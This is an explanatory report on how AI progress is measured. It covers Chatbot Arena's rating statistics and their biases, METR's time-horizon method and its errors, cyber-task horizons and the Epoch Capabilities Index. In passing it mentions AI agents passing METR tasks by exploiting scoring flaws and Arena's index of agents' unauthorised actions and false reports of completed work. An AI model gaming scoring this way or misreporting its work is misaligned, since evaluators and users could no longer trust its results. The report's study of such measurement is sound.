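Chatbot Arena first used Elo updates, then switched to fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. The fit is a logistic regression in which each vote is a row with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The fitted coefficients are the models' strengths. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site counted a decisive vote as two identical results and a tie as one win and one loss. The site then put the strengths on an Elo scale and shifted them so that an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, always scored 1,114.

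On this scale, Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon means it should win 51% of their battles. The fifteenth-place model is 34 points behind Carbon and should still beat it 45% of the time.

New models have few votes, and retired models stop receiving them. Researchers at the University of Michigan fitted several rating systems to part of the data and checked them against the rest. University of Michigan (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry ratings were accurate only when all the models had similar numbers of comparisons, and that Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, handled uneven numbers better. In July 2025 Arena began giving more weight to rare battles, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). This stops the most frequent battles from dominating the fit, but it adds no votes, and the error bars became wider. Arena also gives each model a rank spread, the range of ranks that these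 error bars allow.

### Length, formatting and tone

Visitors may prefer an answer because it is longer or better laid out. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, added four terms to the regression to separate these effects from the rest:

log-odds that A beats B = θA − θB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The z terms compare the two answers' length, headings, lists and bold text. Each term is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, and LMSYS then normalised the result. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The fit estimates the γ coefficients together with the models' strengths.

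Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. An increase of one unit in normalised length multiplies a model's odds of winning by about 1.28, equivalent to a 43-point rating lead. With all four terms included, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The adjusted strengths estimate how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. But length can be part of what makes an answer good. If a model wins because it explains its reasoning step by step, the regression may attribute the win to length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and proposed randomised trials to address it.

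Arena later also had an AI model classify the tone of each answer, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adding terms for tone and emojis lowered the ratings of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rating of Claude 3.7. After Arena began turning some ordinary chats into battles, voters in those battles favored the answer on the left, and also models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena added corrections for both biases in May 2026. Each correction of this kind removes only a bias that someone has measured, so any others remain in the ratings.

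### What happens to difficulty

Arena's formula has no term for prompt difficulty, because both models answer the same prompt and its difficulty cancels out. Visitors can therefore bring their own prompts without anyone having to rate them. However, this relies on the assumption that a given difference in strength affects the vote equally on every prompt. That assumption can fail on easy prompts, because when both models answer well, the voter has little basis for choosing between them.

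Suppose model A has an ability of 2 and model B an ability of 1. Each answer is either right or wrong, and the 1PL formula gives the chance that it is right. Voters choose the right answer when only one is right, and otherwise pick at random. A then wins with a probability of 0.5 plus half the difference between the two models' chances of being right.

| Prompts | A is right | B is right | A wins the vote | A's lead in Elo points |
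|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (difficulty 1.5) | 62% | 38% | 62% | 87 |
| Easy (difficulty −2) | 98% | 95% | 51% | 10 |
| Half of each | 80% | 67% | 57% | 48 |

The abilities are the same in every row, but A's lead is almost nine times as large on the hard prompts as on the easy ones. Very hard prompts also shrink the lead, because both models usually fail them. At a difficulty of 5, it is again 10 points.

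The same effect can make steady progress look like a slowdown. If the developers of A and B each release a successor with two more units of ability, the new models are still one unit apart. But their chances of answering the hard prompts correctly are now 92% and 82%, and the rating lead shrinks from 87 points to 37. The lead would stay at 87 only if visitors' prompts got harder as fast as the models improved.

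When both answers are right, voters may still prefer the clearer, longer or friendlier one, so easier prompts also give style more influence.

Arena's mix of prompts has changed considerably. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and that mathematics and coding also became more common. The chats that Arena began to count in May 2026 contain longer and harder prompts than earlier ones. In November 2025 the company introduced a separate leaderboard for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total, and reported that these prompts separate models more sharply. This is what the example predicts if most ordinary prompts are too easy.

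### Modelling prompts and voters

One remedy is to let each model's strength depend on the prompt x:

log-odds that A beats B on x = θA(x) − θB(x)

An evaluator cannot estimate these strengths separately for each prompt, because almost every prompt appears in only one battle. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* describes a dataset of 128,287 such prompts, collected for ranking models prompt by prompt. The method has to predict the strengths from the prompt's wording by learning from votes on similar prompts. Arena used more than five million votes to build a product called Max, which sends each prompt to the model predicted to answer it best.

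Prompt-specific ratings can show where models differ, but not how difficult a prompt is, because the predictions depend only on the gaps between the models' ratings. If all the models have nearly equal ratings on a prompt, the prompt could be easy for all of them, too hard for all of them, or a matter of taste.

Voters also differ. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks. In September 2025 Arena started to remove votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. A statistician could instead keep every voter and estimate a reliability r for each one together with the ratings:

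log-odds that this voter prefers A = r(θA − θB)

Here r works like the slope in the 2PL model. It is high for voters who consistently prefer stronger models and zero for voters who pick at random, whose votes have no influence on the ratings. But r is estimated from agreement with the other voters, so if most people miss an error in a persuasive answer, the expert who notices it will look unreliable.

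### Private testing and unequal data

Singh and colleagues assembled data on two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They objected mainly that developers could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google.

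Picking the highest of several noisy scores gives an overestimate even if the versions are identical. To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. The company behind Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the error bars overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can choose between scores can still get an inflated result by picking the higher one.

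The size of the gain was also in dispute. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

The more votes each version gets, the less the best score is inflated by chance. The error bars on the two identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points each. With 27 such copies, the best would score about 22 points too high on average. Enough votes to reduce the standard error to 2 points would reduce that excess to 4.

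Collecting more votes does not remove the effect of choosing between versions that really differ. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059. A version chosen because Arena's voters like it may be no better at anything else, so its score can overstate its general ability. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, which is true for people who want a pleasant chatbot. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, said the public could have used the unpublished scores to judge how reliably a company builds good models.

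The second complaint was about unequal access to Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those that anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. To test whether the data helps, they trained three copies of a small model with different shares of it. The copies' win rates against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, were 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. The experiment does show that training on one population's prompts can raise a score without making a model more knowledgeable.

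Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows any developer to test several anonymous versions, as far as capacity permits, and to withdraw them. If the developer then releases one, Arena marks its score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The new votes reduce the bias from noise, but developers can still select the version that best suits voters' tastes.

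### Two votes that changed the leader

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the ranking. They estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and refitted the ratings to confirm the change. In a public set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Both votes recorded surprising losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

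Upsets like these affect the ratings most. On other leaderboards, changing the leader took 28 of 29,845 votes on questions about images and 61 of 24,469 on web search. MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully chosen questions, was much more robust, and changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that better prompts and judges explain this, though larger gaps between the six models in that test would have the same effect.

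The two versions of GPT-4 were almost level, and removing the votes barely changed their scores, so the finding is less alarming than it sounds. Professional basketball gave a similar result: 17 of 109,892 games decided which team had the highest rating. The test shows that first place means little when the lead is very small.

On the leaderboard of late 2026, only 2 points separated seventh place from tenth, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. For a model with 27,000 votes, removing one defeat that it had a 90% chance of avoiding raises its score by roughly 0.02 points, so removing about 90 such defeats would raise it by 2 points. Deliberate manipulation at this scale is a real possibility. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks.

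### Reading the scores as a trend

An unaltered model should keep the same ability. The table shows the scores of four models. The scores for early August and early September come from IT之家's weekly reports, and those for late November come from Arena's own leaderboard and the later weekly report.

| Model | August | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,509 | 1,507 | 1,504 |
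| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,505 | 1,505 | 1,503 |
| Kimi K3 (Max) | 1,485 | 1,489 | 1,488 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,496 | 1,480 | 1,484 |

The first three models' scores changed by at most 5 points, about the size of the published error bars. Qwen3.8-Max entered the leaderboard in fifth place, but five weeks later it had lost 16 points and dropped to 22nd. A new model's first score is therefore a poor basis for a trend line, especially when the top fifteen models are within 34 points of each other.

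Over longer periods, it is harder to tell what the points measure. Claude Fable 5.2 entered the leaderboard in November 2026 with 1,502 points, one fewer than Claude Opus 4.6, which the research group Epoch AI dates to February. If the points measured ability, these scores would mean that Anthropic had made no progress in nine months. But *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 led Arena's separate ranking of models that carry out tasks as agents. In that ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon came fourth and Argon eleventh. Everyday prompts may be too easy to show what the newer Claude model can do, or voters may like the older one's manner as much, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

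Retiring old models can also distort the ranking if the mix of tasks changes over time. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type and 20% on the second. The first thousand battles used mostly the first type and the next thousand mostly the second. When D left halfway through, the models finished in a different order than when all four stayed. D's early defeats still counted, but it missed most of the battles on tasks that suited it.

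On the real site, Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although only 47 models were officially listed as retired. Comparisons between a model from 2023 and one from 2026 therefore rely on a chain of models that faced different prompts and voters. As a result, a 50-point gap can mean different things at different times, even if one old model's score is held fixed.

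The leaderboard has one advantage over a fixed benchmark, which is that visitors keep bringing new prompts. It is good evidence of which current models people prefer to chat with. But how fast its top score rises depends on changes in prompts, voters, style and the company's methods as well as changes in ability, so a change in that rate is weak evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down.

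### When voters cannot judge success

Most people can say which of two poems they prefer, but few could tell just by reading which of two programs would break into a secure network or which laboratory protocol would work. *Style Over Substance (2025)* found that judges rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities improved the ratings from AI judges but did not significantly improve those from crowd workers. A confident, well-written attack plan that fails could therefore get more votes than a terse one that works.

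Refusals also distort the comparison. Developers train public models to decline dangerous requests, and a visitor who wanted an answer will probably vote against a refusal. That vote reflects whether the model answered, so a capable model with strict safeguards could rank below a weaker one that attempts everything.

Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked agents by what happens during their work, including how often their commands fail and how often users correct them. In October it added an index of unauthorised actions and false reports of completed work. These records measure success or failure more directly than preference votes do, but an AI judge decides which commands count as failures, and the tasks are whatever users bring. Measuring progress in cyberattacks or automated research requires tasks chosen for that purpose, with outcomes that a program or an expert can check.

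## METR's time horizons, with difficulty measured in human working time

An evaluator can also measure difficulty without using any AI results, by timing skilled people on the same tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous levels of autonomy, uses this method in its best-known measure, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best systems had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The paper calculates that if this trend continued and carried over to real software work, within five years AI would be able to automate many tasks that take a person a month.

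### The tasks and the people

The first version of the test had 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revised suite of 228, including 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists 157 tasks from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems. Another 66 are short tasks, some of which take a person about a second, and five are AI research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. No task takes a person more than 30 hours.

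METR contracts professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help.

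Each AI model works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and lets it act step by step. It usually makes six to eight attempts at each task, each scored as a pass or a failure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and rescore them where necessary. The scaffold can affect the result. When METR moved its tests to different software, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse on the same tasks.

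### From pass rates to a horizon

METR fits a separate curve to each system's results:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β is the slope. This is the 2PL formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that METR knows the difficulties in advance and the slope varies by system instead of by task. The slope therefore measures what Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo called generality.

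METR fits the model by maximum likelihood. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so sixteen tasks from one family count as much as four unrelated ones. This reduces the influence of near-copies but does not remove it.

Once h and β are known, the horizon for any success rate p follows:

p horizon = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

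For 80%, the last part becomes (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope β of about 0.59. Its curve gives these predictions.

| Human time for the task | Predicted pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

Doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5, so a system with a 12-hour horizon still fails nearly one in five tasks that take a person an hour. The horizon is measured in the time people need for a task, not the time the system spends working on its own. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people.

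Tasks of similar length can differ a great deal in how hard they are for a given system, so a predicted pass rate of 50% does not mean that the system has an even chance of passing each one. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

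Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which makes "80% success" ambiguous, as *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out. It could mean 80% success on a task of typical difficulty for its length, or on a task picked at random from those of that length. Suppose a system has an 80% chance on a typical one-hour task, but half of all one-hour tasks are 3 log-odds units easier than that and half are 3 units harder. It passes the easier ones 99% of the time and the harder ones 17% of the time, so its chance on a random one-hour task is 58%. The analysis places METR's figure nearer to the typical-task meaning. But METR fits one curve to all the tasks, with no term for a task that is unusually hard for its length, so the curve seems closer to describing success on a random task.

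METR does not publish horizons for 99% success because estimating them would require many more short tasks, and the estimates would be very sensitive to broken tasks. If 2% of the tasks at every length were impossible to pass, no system could reach 99% at any length.

### The trend across release dates

To measure progress, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against each system's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The table gives some horizons from the revised suite.

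| System | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The intervals show how much a horizon might change with a different set of similar tasks. The low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5. But both models took the same tasks, so an unusually easy selection would have raised both horizons, and the evidence that Opus 4.6 is better is therefore stronger than the interval alone suggests.

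Horizons grew faster in recent years than over the whole period, and faster on the revised suite than on the original one.

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for the whole period are not independent, because METR did not retest its three oldest models and used their original horizons in both calculations. The revision raised the estimated growth since 2023 from about 4.6-fold a year to about 6.9-fold. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new rate is within the old one's interval, but the change is still large given that it came from a better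 selection of the same kind of tasks.

The data leave even more room for disagreement about the future. The analysis of trajectories fitted several trend shapes to METR's results and projected when a system would reach a horizon of one month. On a logarithmic scale, a straight-line trend gave September 2028 and a quadratic one November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, used as a marker for very advanced AI, the dates were July 2032 and December 2029. METR found that steady doubling fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. That rules out some shapes, but not a gentle upward curve.

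### Advantages of timing people

Human working time is easier to interpret than Elo ratings, because most people can picture an afternoon's work but few can judge what a 50-point lead means. Time also has a true zero, which ability scales lack, so a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour one. However, a system with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as able.

METR's difficulty ratings also stay the same when new systems are tested. In a joint fit, each new set of results can change the estimated difficulty of every task, and therefore the estimated ability of every older system. METR fits each system separately, so testing a new model doesn't change GPT-4's horizon. METR can also compare an old system with a new one without a chain of intermediate systems, as long as both took tasks that people had timed. And it can add a task that no system can yet do and know roughly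 where it belongs on the scale.

The drawback is that METR needs good timings, and paying professionals to do the tasks gets more expensive as the tasks get longer. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the other 26. The best systems' horizons depend most on these long tasks.

### When systems outgrow the tasks

A system that passed every task in the suite would have no finite horizon, for the same reason that it would have no finite ability estimate. Real systems still fail some tasks, but if a system passes most of the longest ones, its curve may cross 50% near or beyond the length of the longest task. Its horizon is then mainly an extrapolation from shorter tasks.

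Claude Opus 4.6 nearly saturated METR's task suite in early 2026. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, compared with five for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast was much too conservative, but did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the nearly saturated suite could hardly distinguish between levels of ability in that range.

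METR's own checks show that a few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over seven, while most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. The drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from RE-Bench, which consists of optimisation problems. On one RE-Bench task, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 passed every time. On three others, the pass rate rose from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 may simply be good at optimisation problems. Small samples affected the original suite too. *How to game the METR plot* objects that it had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range through which the best systems advanced in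 2025.

The logistic curve can also give a model a lower 50% horizon for better results. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the best-fitting slope shallower, which moves the 50% point further out. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

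Until March 2026, a coding mistake in METR's program added a penalty that flattened every curve slightly. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other curves, and the reasonable ones lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every system, which amounts to the 1PL model with known difficulties, best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. With that curve, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is a little over eight hours.

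In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. They were unreliable because the suite had too few tasks that the newest models failed.

METR therefore made the tests longer and broader. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But with longer tasks, more of the human working times are estimated rather than measured, so the new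 suite has replaced some of the uncertainty about ability with uncertainty about difficulty.

### Errors in the timings

METR compared its timings with each other and estimates that 80% of the times of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. A task whose true length is two hours could therefore appear in the data as a six-hour task.

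Random errors in the task times do not cancel out, because many of the longest recorded times are too high by chance. A system that passes those tasks therefore looks better than it is. When METR counted every task above eight hours as exactly eight hours, recent 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%. METR also tried a method called SIMEX, which adds noise to the times, measures how the horizons change, and extrapolates back to estimate what they would be without noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

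Errors in the timings may have exaggerated the most recent progress, because they raised the newest models' time horizons but hardly affected those of models before Opus 4.5.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through to the final results. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas METR's correction for noise lowered them. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

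The doubling time was far more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's professionals all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate would be the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler describes a possible error of this kind that cannot be tested with the published data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart suggests.

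### Human time and difficulty for AI

Even perfectly accurate human timings would measure how hard tasks are for people, which may differ from how hard they are for AI systems. One task can take a person all day because it involves a lot of typing, and another can take ten minutes because it needs one clever idea, but the first may be much easier for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how closely the two kinds of difficulty match. They used item response theory to estimate the difficulty for AI of each of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems, and fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time.

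METR's model assumes that a task's difficulty for AI systems increases linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian found that this is roughly true for most task lengths, but that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. A system can therefore extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with a small gain in ability, but needs a much larger gain to get from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

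The best systems passed through the flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, when horizons grew from 3.5 minutes to an hour. Some of that growth probably reflects the scale more than improvement in the models. Horizons have since grown from one hour to 12, a range where human time is a better guide to difficulty.

METR's approach requires a separate human study for each benchmark, and most benchmarks have none. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead fits the 2PL model to many AI systems' results, which gives each task a difficulty. It then uses tasks with known human times to find how time relates to difficulty, and applies that relationship to tasks nobody has timed. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. If a task known to take one hour has a difficulty of 1, an untimed task with a difficulty of 3 should take a person about 2.26²,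 or roughly five hours.

Difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. This is strong evidence that the two are related, and it makes *BRIDGE* an easy way to convert existing benchmarks into readable units. But it loses the main advantage of timing people, because the difficulties again depend on which systems were tested. A constant factor of 2.26 also cannot reproduce the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where two tasks can be almost equally difficult for AI even though one takes a person ten times as long.

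The relationship is weaker outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other kinds of benchmark, many of which publish only an overall score. A single score cannot determine both a horizon and a slope, so METR used the average slope from its original suite, where the odds of failure rise about 1.8-fold each time task length doubles. It excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if doubling task length raised those odds by less than 1.28-fold for most models. On such a benchmark, the time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of whether an AI system will pass. Where the method worked, METR found similar exponential trends at different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

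### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people, unstated goals and results that are hard to score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they succeed much less often when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

The human times also come from people who are new to the task. METR compares them to a freelancer or a recent hire, who would need longer than an employee who knows the project. A system with an eight-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

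In its November 2026 update, METR tested this gap directly with tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to measure is a large part of AI research, so these results are a reason not to equate a long time horizon on software tasks with the ability to automate that research.

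Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected time horizons for the latest models with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal use of AI. The projections were based on the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rise along with time horizons. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. This is a strong reason not to read METR's scale as a forecast of what AI can do in an office, but it does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Because the projected horizons were extrapolations, the gap combines any error in extending the trend with the difference between clean tasks and real ones.

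### Time horizons for cyberattacks

METR's suite mixes cybersecurity with other technical work, so its overall trend cannot show how fast AI is improving at cyberattacks. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), Sean Peters applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks, with estimated human completion times from under a second to 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every five months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported slower growth in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, with the length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided doubling about every eight months.

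One of these rates is faster than METR's seven-month doubling time for software since 2019 and the other is slower, so they do not establish whether cyber skills were growing faster or slower than software skills. Both also predate the models of 2026. The six-minute horizon is even harder to compare with o3's horizon of about two hours on METR's tasks, because one of Peters's sources, the Cybench benchmark, takes its times from the fastest team in real hacking competitions. An ordinary professional could take far longer on the same problem. If all the times are too short by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct, but the horizon underestimates what the model could do in place of a typical attacker.

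Instead of timing people, evaluators can ask experts to sort tasks into difficulty levels. The Institute also describes its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. It reported that AI success on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to about 50% in late 2025, and that a model had for the first time completed tasks meant for experts with more than ten years of experience. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, groups its attack challenges into easy, medium and hard. Such levels, like ratings based on a task's content, require neither human timings nor AI results, and they can cover attacks that would take weeks to time.

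The experts' labels rank tasks by difficulty but don't show how far apart the levels are. The rise from 10% to 50% on apprentice-level tasks is a gain of about 2 log-odds units, provided the tasks stayed the same. Another 2 units might bring a model to the next level or leave it far short, depending on the distance between the levels. To predict when models would reach the hardest level, an evaluator would still have to estimate that distance from human times or from the models' own results.

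## The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks have no human timings, but AI developers and independent testers have published scores on dozens of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines such scores into one scale, without paid professionals or visitors' votes. Epoch AI, which runs the index, fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. Anthropic uses its own version of the index.

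*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. The researchers worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the research. Epoch AI alone has the rights to the index, according to its *Overview*.

### Whole benchmarks as test items

The model predicts a score for every pairing of an AI model with a benchmark:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D))

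Here C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. This is the 2PL formula applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single task, so it gives the share of tasks passed rather than the chance of passing one.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI and WeirdML as an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points, but different slopes. ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML of unusual machine-learning problems that a model has to solve by writing code.

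| Capability | Predicted score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Predicted score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model's score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models more sharply when their capability is close to its difficulty, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range of capability.

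A benchmark's slope depends largely on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. The curve is steep when the tasks are all about equally hard, because models start to pass most of them at about the same level of capability, and more gradual when difficulty varies widely. The formula cannot describe a benchmark that has easy tasks and hard tasks with nothing in between. If half the tasks have a difficulty of −4 in log-odds units and the other half +4, a model with an ability of −1 would score 48% and one with an ability of 1 would score 52%. The real curve is almost flat around 50%, where the formula's curve is steepest.

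Ho and colleagues used average scores on each benchmark because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. This let them cover many more benchmarks, over a longer period, than earlier work that applied item response theory to language models. But each average counts as one score, so MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, counts no more than a much smaller benchmark.

It also means that splitting a benchmark in two doubles its weight. Suppose a model scores 73% on a coding benchmark and 27% on a vision benchmark, and the two have the same difficulty and slope. The best-fitting capability predicts 50% on both. If someone splits the coding benchmark into two halves and the model scores 73% on each, the fit now includes two high scores and one low one, and the prediction rises to 58%. The model's rating goes up although it has answered the same questions. A fit to single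 questions would not change, because it does not depend on which benchmark a question belongs to.

### Fitting 1,324 scores

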